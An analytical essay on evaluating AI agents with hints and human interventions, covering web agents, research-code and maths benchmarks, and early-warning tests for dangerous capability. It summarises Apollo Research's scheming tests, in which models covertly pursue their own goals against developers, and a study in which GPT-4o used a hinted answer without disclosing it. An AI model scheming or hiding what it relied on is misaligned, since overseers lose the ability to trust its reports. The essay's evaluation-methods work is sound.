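On the 11 realistic tasks, help raised the number of successes from one to eight. Without help, the agent did much worse on these tasks than on the basic exercises, but with help it did better on them. However, the reported success rates don't account for the number of interventions, so a task that took three instructions counts the same as one that took ten. The instructions also varied in how much they revealed. One published example only tells the agent to keep exploring, while another tells it which flaw it failed to exploit. Part of the gain may have come from the software, which cleared the agent's memory after each subtask and kept only a report.

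By December 2025, according to *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete penetration-testing tasks on its own. Agents therefore had high success rates with help before they could do this kind of work alone, as we would hope from an early warning. But a single round of testing could not have shown how soon they would succeed alone, and neither could Cybench's subtask scores.

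*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) counted interventions on 27 web tasks. The software displays the agent's next planned action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the person watching objects. That person can also take over for as long as they like, and the whole period until they hand back control counts as one intervention.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate alone | 48% | 4% |
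| Success rate with help | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Steps taken by the human per task | 1.14 | 4.15 |
| Tasks in which the agent took the final step | 52% | 5% |

Llama needed about 1.6 times as many interventions as GPT-4o, but 3.6 times as many human steps. Counting interventions understates the gap between the models because people did much more each time they took over from Llama. People working alone completed 89% of the tasks, slightly more than they did with Llama. A high success rate with help can therefore reflect the helper's ability more than the model's.

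The helpers were three of the paper's authors, and the figures are averages over all three. Ou and colleagues say that the results might vary with the user, and a later study with the same software supports this. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people do the same ten web tasks, plus ten of their own choice, with the same GPT-4o agent. They sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, and whether they gave control back. One group never intervened and another intervened often, so an evaluator counting interventions would have concluded that the agent needed no help in the first group and a lot in the second.

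These were ordinary users without shared instructions on when to step in, and they could repeat a task and choose which run to submit. Experts following a common rule would probably agree more. But the counts also leave out some human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides human effort into explaining the task, splitting it up, checking the output and correcting errors. Someone who watches a whole run without stepping in has done a lot of checking, but neither the number of interventions nor the number of human steps includes it. To compare counts across models, an evaluator would have to decide in advance when a helper may step in and how much they may reveal.

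## Hints in research code, mathematics and puzzles

Someone who steps in while an agent works may unknowingly help one model more than another. Evaluators can avoid this by writing the hints before the test and giving every model the same ones. They can then compare how well models do with a fixed hint, or strengthen the hint step by step and record the weakest one with which each model succeeds. The second method resembles the graduated prompts that Campione and Brown used with children. Like counting expert help in bits, it treats needing less help as a sign of greater ability. It also assumes that a model that succeeds with a small hint will succeed with a larger one, which is often false.

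### Reproducing speed records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) used fixed hints to test agents on AI research code. The tasks come from the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a version of GPT-2, a small language model, to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. The benchmark turns 19 of their improvements into tasks. In each, the agent starts from the program that held the record and tries to match the speed of the next record, with up to 20 hours of training runs.

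The hints describe what the next record-holder changed, in one of three formats:

- *Pseudocode* outlines the changes in simplified code.
- *A text description* explains the changes and the reasons for them.
- *A mini-paper* presents them in the style of a scientific article.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the models under test, drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

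(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record).

For example, one contestant used a new training method called Muon to cut the training time by 6.5 minutes, from 31.4 to 24.9. An agent that cuts it from 31.4 to 28 minutes recovers 52% of that improvement (3.4/6.5). An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that beats the next record scores more than 100%. All 19 tasks count equally in the average, although the first improvement saved 13.6 minutes and the last only 3.5 seconds. On the last task, a random variation of one second would change the score by 28 percentage points.

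Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the results with hints, averaged over five versions of the software around the model:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Text description | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| Pseudocode and text | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
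| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

The highest score was 46%, which o3-mini reached with all three hints and one version of the software. In the nine other set-ups that combined hints, o3-mini did worse than with pseudocode alone. R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues think it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and produced faulty code. But with all three hints, R1 scored up to 41%.

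All four models came out in early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do, but they are more useful as evidence about hints.

### Having the idea and carrying it out

Hints can help show whether an agent lacks an idea or the skill to carry it out. If it fails alone but succeeds when told what to do, it was probably missing the idea. o3-mini recovered at least twice as much of the speed-up with pseudocode as without hints, so missing ideas were part of its problem. But it still missed more than half of the speed-up with the changes spelled out, so better ideas alone would not have been enough.

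A small gain from a hint is harder to interpret, because the agent may already have had the idea or may be unable to use it. The score with the hint helps to distinguish these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered only about a fifth of the speed-up even with all three hints, so a lack of ideas can't have been its only problem. Readers can't see this if an evaluator publishes only the difference between the hinted and unhinted scores.

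The separation isn't clean, because a detailed hint also supplies part of the solution. The pseudocode for the first task, for example, gives the new batch size (the amount of data processed at a time). An agent can also gain speed with an idea of its own, and the score doesn't distinguish this from following the hint. To check, Zhao and colleagues compared the agents' code with the record-holders'. Agents whose code was more similar tended to recover more of the speed-up, especially when they had the more detailed hints.

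A third possibility is that the agent has the idea but doesn't know the tools. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have come out after the models' training data ended. Explaining the module to the models, with examples, didn't help. R1's score on that task fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's fell from 10% to 6%.

Each task started from a program written by the best human contestants, which also helped the agents but doesn't count as a hint. When o3-mini instead had to build on its own code from one task to the next, with all three hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human program. As with golden solutions, starting from the human program made the agent look more capable.

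### When more help lowers the score

o3-mini recovered 41% with pseudocode but only 16% with a mini-paper, even though R1, which wrote the mini-papers, was instructed to include the pseudocode in them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini makes poorer use of long prompts.

Errors in the hints may have contributed. The text description for the first task describes a rise in the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase. An agent that tripled 0.0015 would have trained with a very different setting from one that used 0.0018. Hints therefore differ in quality as well as in how much they reveal, so they shouldn't be ranked by length.

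The clearest evidence against the assumption that more help is always better comes from mathematics. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, wanted to train models to reason at less length on easy problems, so they needed to know how much reasoning each problem required. They had one model write out its reasoning and cut this text into pieces at phrases such as "wait" or "let me verify". They then gave a second model, which normally answers without long reasoning, the first *k* pieces along with the problem. The least help needed is

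*K*\* = the smallest *k* with which the second model gets the right answer.

If the model succeeds without any pieces, *K*\* is 0. For 68–75% of problems, success with *k* pieces did not guarantee success with *k* + 1. A model might solve a problem with three pieces, fail with four to eight, and solve it again with nine or more.

Fan and colleagues think that later pieces can distract the model, which is plausible because the text records someone else's thinking, including the wrong turns. Only 421 of the original solutions to their roughly 1,000 training problems ended with a correct answer. A longer extract from one of the others may lead the second model further towards a wrong answer. A clean human solution, revealed line by line, would probably do less harm.

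Chance could also explain a good deal of the unevenness. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time once it has enough help. If an evaluator tests ten longer hints with one attempt each, the chance of at least one failure is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), even if none of the longer hints does harm. Fan and colleagues' procedure for finding *K*\* makes one attempt at each hint length, and they don't clearly say how many attempts the 68–75% figure is based on.

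### The least help needed as a score

Whatever the cause, unevenness makes the smallest amount of help needed an unreliable score, because the result can depend on how the evaluator searches. In the example where the model succeeds with three pieces and then again from nine onwards, an evaluator who adds one piece at a time reports 3. An evaluator who repeatedly halves the range to save effort starts with 8 of the 16 pieces, sees a failure, tries only longer hints, and reports 9, which makes the model appear to need three times as much help.

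The score can also mislead when hints have no effect. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time regardless of the hint. If the evaluator starts with no hint, adds one piece after each failure, and stops at the first success, the model will receive four pieces on average. A reader would think the model needed the hints, when it only needed an average of five tries. A model with a 10% solve rate would appear to need nine pieces. The score would rank the two models correctly, but it would only be the solve rate in another form.

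Fan and colleagues assign the highest possible value of *K*\* both to problems that need the whole text and to problems that the model never solves. In their training set, 36% of the problems needed no hint, 26% needed part of the text, and 38% got the highest value. Within that last group, the score doesn't distinguish problems just out of reach from hopeless ones, so the floor effect returns. The search also stops early to save computation, so a longer extract might have been enough for some of these problems.

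A better measure is the success rate at each of a few hint levels, with several attempts per level. Five levels with ten attempts each would take 50 attempts per problem, and the results would show a dip at one level without letting it decide the score. If a single number is needed, the evaluator could report the lowest hint level where the success rate is above half both there and at every higher level. A lucky success with a weak hint would then affect the score much less.

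### Puzzles with and without their hints

In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of hints by removing them. Their benchmark contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems for others to solve. The person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks the correct solution. About a fifth of the puzzles also have hints added by the poster.

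Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the same 255 puzzles twice, once as posted and once with any hints removed. Only 40 of the puzzles had hints, and a few runs failed for technical reasons.

| Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol: with hints | Without | Claude Opus 5.5: with hints | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | 55.3% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| With two or more hints | 64.7% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 21.1% |
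| No hints (same prompt both times) | 78.5% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

Removing the hints lowered Sol's score by 10.5 points and Opus's by 15.0. Sol went from 21 correct puzzles to 17, and Opus from 20 to 14. Nearly all of this loss was on puzzles with two or more hints, where Sol's total fell by four and Opus's by five. On the 21 puzzles with a single hint, Sol's total didn't change and Opus's fell by one.

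The puzzles without hints are a good control, because any change between the two runs must be chance. Their total moved by at most 1.4 points. Comparing that directly with the drops of 10 and 15 points on the puzzles with hints would make the drops look too significant, because there were more than 200 puzzles without hints and only about 40 with them, and chance moves the score of a smaller set more. Individual answers on the puzzles without hints changed more than the total, with 9–13 going from right to wrong and a similar number going the other way. If the puzzles with hints changed at the same rate, chance alone would typically move their total by about two puzzles. Sol lost four, about twice that amount, and Opus lost six, about three times.

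The hints therefore probably helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The noise may also be larger than this estimate, since the puzzles with hints are harder and a model's answers may vary more on them. Both models did worse on these puzzles even with the hints. One likely reason is that people add hints when nobody has solved their puzzle. If so, the number of hints partly measures difficulty, and the table can't show whether a second hint is worth more than the first. An evaluator could test this by adding the hints one at a time to the same puzzles.

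### Hints that give too much away

If a hint contains the answer, a model can score well by copying it instead of solving the problem. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on problems from the AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest with whole-number answers. The model got 17.5% right without a hint and 70.8% when the prompt included the final answer. It mentioned the hint in only 3.1% of its replies, so someone reading its explanations usually couldn't have told that it had been given the answer. The same risk applies to the hinted runs that developers describe in their safety reports.

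A long series of hints can give away the method even when the final answer is hidden. In *HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote hints for small models. It was given the published solution to each problem, or only the final answer if there was no published solution. It was told not to reveal the answer or later steps, and the researchers checked the hints for this. Scores on the 2024 AIME rose by up to 48 percentage points, or 14 of the 29 problems used. But each problem came with 12 hints on average, and each hint pointed to the next step. A model that succeeds with this much guidance can carry out someone else's plan but may still be far from finding such a plan itself.

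Hossain and colleagues also trained a small model to write hints without seeing the solution. The model couldn't solve the problems itself, but its hints improved other models' scores. The hints may have conveyed general knowledge of how to approach such problems. They may also have helped simply by making the solver work in short steps, since it received one hint at a time and continued from its earlier work. A control run that gave the solver the same number of prompts with no useful content would show how much of the gain comes from the extra steps.

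Evaluators could also check for leaks by giving a model the hints without the problem. If it often gets the right answer anyway, the hints reveal too much.

### Hints that suit one model

Zhao and colleagues' results show that the choice of hint can change which model seems closest to doing this work. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 41% of the speed-up and R1 recovered 13%. With all three hints, the two models were nearly level at 36% and 34%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than R1 with pseudocode, but slightly better than o3-mini with a mini-paper.

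It is also hard to tell in advance which hints will suit a model. R1 had drafted the hints, yet it benefited less from the pseudocode than o3-mini did. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that, in small models, hints that led to correct answers differed very little in meaning from hints that didn't. That comparison used keywords, so it may have missed a single decisive detail, but it suggests that evaluators need to test their hints as well as read them.

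The most useful hints may also change as a model improves. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of hints for training a small model on very hard mathematics problems. Hints that the model wrote from a reference solution and kept rewriting during training worked better than hints it had written at the start or hints from a stronger model. If an evaluator uses the same hints for several years, scores could therefore change because the hints suit newer models better or worse. Averaging results across several wordings at each hint level would reduce this risk.

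The puzzle hints at least have the advantage that people wrote them for other people, before anyone tested these models on them. They could still suit one model better than another, but nobody chose them because they worked on a particular model.

### Solutions the model has already seen

A model that has seen the solution in training may appear to need little or no help. A hint could also work by triggering recall of the solution, so a large gain doesn't always mean that the model used the hint to reason. The speedrunning records are public, and many may have been in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues note that neither R1 nor o3-mini reproduced the speed-ups accurately, which makes simple copying less likely, but they expect memorization to become a bigger problem as scores rise.

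Puzzling-Bench records when each puzzle was posted, which allows a partial check for memorization. All nine models tested scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted since May 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, fell from 76.7% to 66.7%. The developers of six of the models say the training data ended before the newer puzzles were posted, so memory of the older puzzles could explain the drop in those models.

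However, Grok 4.7 had the largest drop and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the third largest, and the training data of both extends to June 2026, which suggests that the newer puzzles may just be harder. The test includes only 56 newer puzzles, and only the three largest drops are clearly bigger than chance would produce. Comparing the gain from hints on old and new puzzles would be more informative about hints, but 40 hinted puzzles in total are too few for this.

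### Records from training with hints

Some developers now use graded hints to train models, and researchers could use their records to test whether needing less help is an early sign of success. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Scaf-GRPO*, a model that fails all its attempts at a problem gets a hint that names the relevant concept. If it still fails, it gets an outline of a plan and then, if needed, a concrete calculation step. In the first 300 training steps, the researchers counted 2,670 cases in which a small model (1.5 billion parameters) went from needing hints on a problem to solving it without them.

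Many problems that were solvable only with hints later became solvable without them. To use hint levels for forecasting, an evaluator would also need to know whether problems that needed only a concept hint became solvable without hints sooner than those that needed a calculation step. The published total doesn't separate the levels. In one example in the paper, the model did progress in the expected order, from the most concrete hints to a concept hint and then to no hint. Even a full breakdown might not apply to a new model that learned in another way, because the models in the paper trained on their hinted successes.

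Liao and colleagues also give a formula that can help evaluators choose the strength of a hint. In the type of training they study, a model learns from a problem only if a group of attempts contains both successes and failures. With *G* attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*. For eight attempts, it is about 8% when *p* is 1% and 99% when *p* is 50%. A hint that brings the success rate close to a half is therefore the most useful for training. It is also a good choice for comparing models, which may all fail with a weaker hint or all succeed with a stronger one.

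## Hinted and easier tests as warnings of dangerous capability

A developer can test a model on easier versions of a dangerous task, or on versions with hints, and treat success as a warning that the model is approaching a capability threshold. The warning has to come early enough for the developer to prepare before the model can do the real task, but it doesn't have to give an accurate solve rate.

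### Apollo Research's check of its own tests

*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) checks this idea directly. In May 2024, Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built tests of two abilities it considered important components of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims). The abilities were reasoning about itself and its situation, and keeping track of what another person knew. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else.

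Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo later ran both the early-warning tests and the scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, to see whether scores on the first predicted scores on the second.

The hints mostly made the tests easier, as intended. From the easy to the medium version, scores on the early-warning tests fell in 75.9% of cases and rose in 8.3%, while scores on the scheming tests fell in 55.3% and rose in 7.9%. The rest were ties. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both, which is again a floor effect.

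Apollo Research then compared the two sets in three ways:

- *Pass marks.* A useful alarm would support a rule such as "no model that scores below 30% on the early-warning tests scores above 10% on scheming". Apollo tried 100 pairs of pass marks at each difficulty level. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming mark was so high that the rule was almost trivially true. Many of the more useful pairs had misses.
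- *Order.* If the early-warning abilities come first, models should score higher on those tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones.
- *Straight-line prediction.* Early-warning scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. Predictions from easy versions to easy versions worked best.

Apollo concluded that the easy versions were somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or misleading. That is not good enough for high-stakes decisions. In practice the problem would be harder, because a developer has to choose the pass marks before seeing any results on the dangerous task.

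### Why the tests predicted so little

The hard early-warning tests probably measured something that scheming doesn't require. Models shouldn't do better at scheming than on a test that measures only an ability scheming depends on. Apollo Research thinks the hard versions often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing without a hint that something was altering the model's output. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. The hints removed the need for that insight, which may be why the easy versions predicted scheming better.

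The scheming tests measure inclination as well as ability. A model that could scheme but isn't inclined to will score zero, and a test of ability can't predict that. Scores on the early-warning tests have a correlation of 0.82 with an index of general ability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests, which fits this explanation. Squaring the correlations shows that general ability explains about 67% of the variation in early-warning scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores.

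In the early-warning tests, the hints mostly give information about the task. In the scheming tests, the easier versions also tell the model to ask whether its developers share its goals, and the easiest version suggests what to do if they don't. A model that schemes after reading this may partly be following instructions, so the easy and hard versions differ in more than difficulty.

Finally, 22 models is a small sample. If the calculation used all of them, a correlation would have to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the observed 0.41 falls just short. Even if five models had passed the pass mark for scheming and the early-warning tests had flagged all five, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be 45%. With 100 pairs of pass marks, a few may also look good by chance.

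Apollo recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, so that evaluators don't have to guess which components matter. But as long as every model fails the direct test, evaluators still need a graded score.

### OpenAI's three levels of help

Adding hints to the direct test is one way to get such a score. In April 2025, OpenAI did this in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model). It used two simulated networks, one modelled on a small online retailer and a simpler one with two machines. Each model attacked them under three conditions:

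- *No hints:* the model gets the goal and a login key.
- *With hints:* it also gets a rough plan.
- *With solution code:* it gets partly written code for the attack.

No model solved either network without hints, and none did with the plan, in 30 attempts per condition on the retailer's network and 16 on the simpler one. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. Older models still struggled with the retailer's network, though o1 and o3-mini could solve the simpler one. OpenAI also recorded milestones, and by that measure o3 and o4-mini got much further into the retailer's network with the plan than without hints. They then got stuck when they had to run their own commands on its web server, a step the code got them past.

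In July, OpenAI repeated the three conditions for ChatGPT agent, with much the same results. In August, for GPT-5, OpenAI expanded the test to five networks and dropped the solution code because it made the task too easy. The retailer network shows how the need for help fell:

| System card | Model | Least help with which it solved the retailer network |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Partly written code |
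| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Partly written code |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Rough plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | None |

The help needed had been falling since April, while unaided attempts all failed until November, which is the pattern an early warning should show. Results on the other networks fit it too. In August, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved four of the five with hints but only the simplest without them. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved all four unaided.

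The hinted results were less useful for predicting which networks models would solve next. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini did not solve the fifth network, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists that network among those GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved. The warning also depended on which model OpenAI tested. The larger gpt-5-thinking solved only two networks with hints, and not often, probably because it tended to stop working sooner. Some of the November improvement came from letting the model keep working after its memory filled up, which would have been hard to predict from a test with hints in August.

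Part of the gap between hinted and unaided success may reflect too few attempts. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided attempts at the simpler network in July, then solved it once in 30 attempts in August. A model with a true solve rate of 1 in 30 would have a 58% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

### What OpenAI concluded about its thresholds

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In April 2025, OpenAI said o3 and o4-mini were below this threshold, partly because they needed solution code. It expected later models to do better and had begun building harder tests. In August, OpenAI made a similar argument about gpt-5-thinking-mini, which needed "a nontrivial amount of aid" on most of the networks.

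OpenAI therefore took more reassurance from the need for hints than alarm from success with them. Both readings are reasonable. When a model succeeds only if it is given a plan, that is evidence that it is below the threshold today, but it also suggests that a later model may soon cross it.

By November, OpenAI no longer reported a condition with hints. It gave a pass or fail for each network over 16 attempts, and still judged the model to be below High. The warning in February 2026 came from tests without hints. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had passed all of the company's "canary thresholds", pass marks on three sets of security tests. OpenAI considers these tests necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks are easier than real, defended ones. The model solved 12 of the 15 networks. Hints appeared only in a comparison with earlier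 models, which had solved one of the networks only when told the exact memory addresses they needed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own list of cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.6 no longer included the simulated networks. OpenAI did report partial credit on ExploitBench, where a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model can earn credit for 16 abilities on the way to a complete attack. But OpenAI listed this test as informational and set no threshold for it.

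Partial progress mattered more for "Critical", the threshold above High. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol got partway to such attacks on real software but never completed one, which OpenAI counted as evidence against Critical. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI may well have been right about Sol, but Sol's partial progress came only about two months before Astra crossed the threshold, which is little time to build safeguards.

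### How tests below the threshold help

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical account of what easier tests can and can't do. In their model, each test targets a level of danger *y*, and a system's true level is *y*ₜ. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test. The function *r*(*y*) describes how good the tests are at detecting danger at level *y*. If the system has passed a threshold *y*\*, the chance that the tests haven't yet revealed this is

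*P*(missed) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If *r* is constant, the probability that a system at level *y*ₜ goes undetected is exp(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). With *r* = 0.5, a system five levels past the threshold has an 8% chance of going undetected. The formula includes only tests above the threshold, so no number of easier tests can confirm that a system has crossed it.

The paper illustrates this on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the chances of missing a crossing altogether, with testing four times as sensitive in the "strong" column as in the "weak" one until it drops off:

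| Testing | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good at all levels, threshold at 5 | Close to 0% | Just under 10% |
| Drops off sharply above 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Drops off sharply above 6, threshold set well above that | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Easier tests instead help by keeping the estimate close to the system's true level before it reaches the threshold. With a constant *r*, the estimate ends up about 1/*r* levels too low. If an evaluator does little testing below the threshold, the estimate stays far too low and the system crosses the threshold unexpectedly. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near current systems' level and tests of more severe dangers.

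The model's numbers are only illustrations, and hinted tests don't fit it neatly. The model assumes that a system never passes a test above its true level, but a hint is meant to let a system complete a task it can't do alone. An evaluator could place the hinted task at a lower level, but would have to guess how much lower. The model also assumes that all tests fall in a single order of danger, and Apollo's reversed scores show that even three versions of the same test don't always follow one.

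### False alarms and missed crossings

A developer that gets a warning has to weigh the cost of acting unnecessarily against the cost of doing nothing when the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

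If a missed crossing is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act when *p* is above about 5%.

By this standard, even a mediocre test can be useful. Suppose that 5 of 100 models have crossed the threshold, and that a hinted test gives a warning for 4 of them and for 30% of the other 95. About 12% of the warnings are correct, which is above the 5% cut-off, so the developer should act on them. Without a warning, the remaining risk is about 1.5%, and the developer can do without the safeguards. But if missing a crossing is 100 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the cut-off falls to about 1%. That is below the risk that remains without a warning, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the test result.

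Apollo Research also considers misses more serious than false alarms, and OpenAI accepted the risk of a false alarm with GPT-5.3-Codex. The alarm may have been false, since the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in its suite of multi-stage attacks. An unnecessary precaution would have burdened legitimate security professionals, because OpenAI planned to route some high-risk requests to a weaker model and to make frequent users of risky functions verify their identity. But if OpenAI had missed a real dangerous capability, attackers could have used it without those limits.

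False alarms can also make later misses more likely. Bova and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and, close to a deadline, put their effort into justifying the dismissal. Success with hints is especially easy to dismiss, because someone can always argue that the hint supplied most of the solution. A developer could guard against this by deciding before the test how to respond to each result. If the model succeeds when given a rough plan, the developer might run several hundred unaided attempts and start work on safeguards early. Neither step would burden users if the alarm turned out to be false. Restrictions on users could wait until the model succeeds without help.
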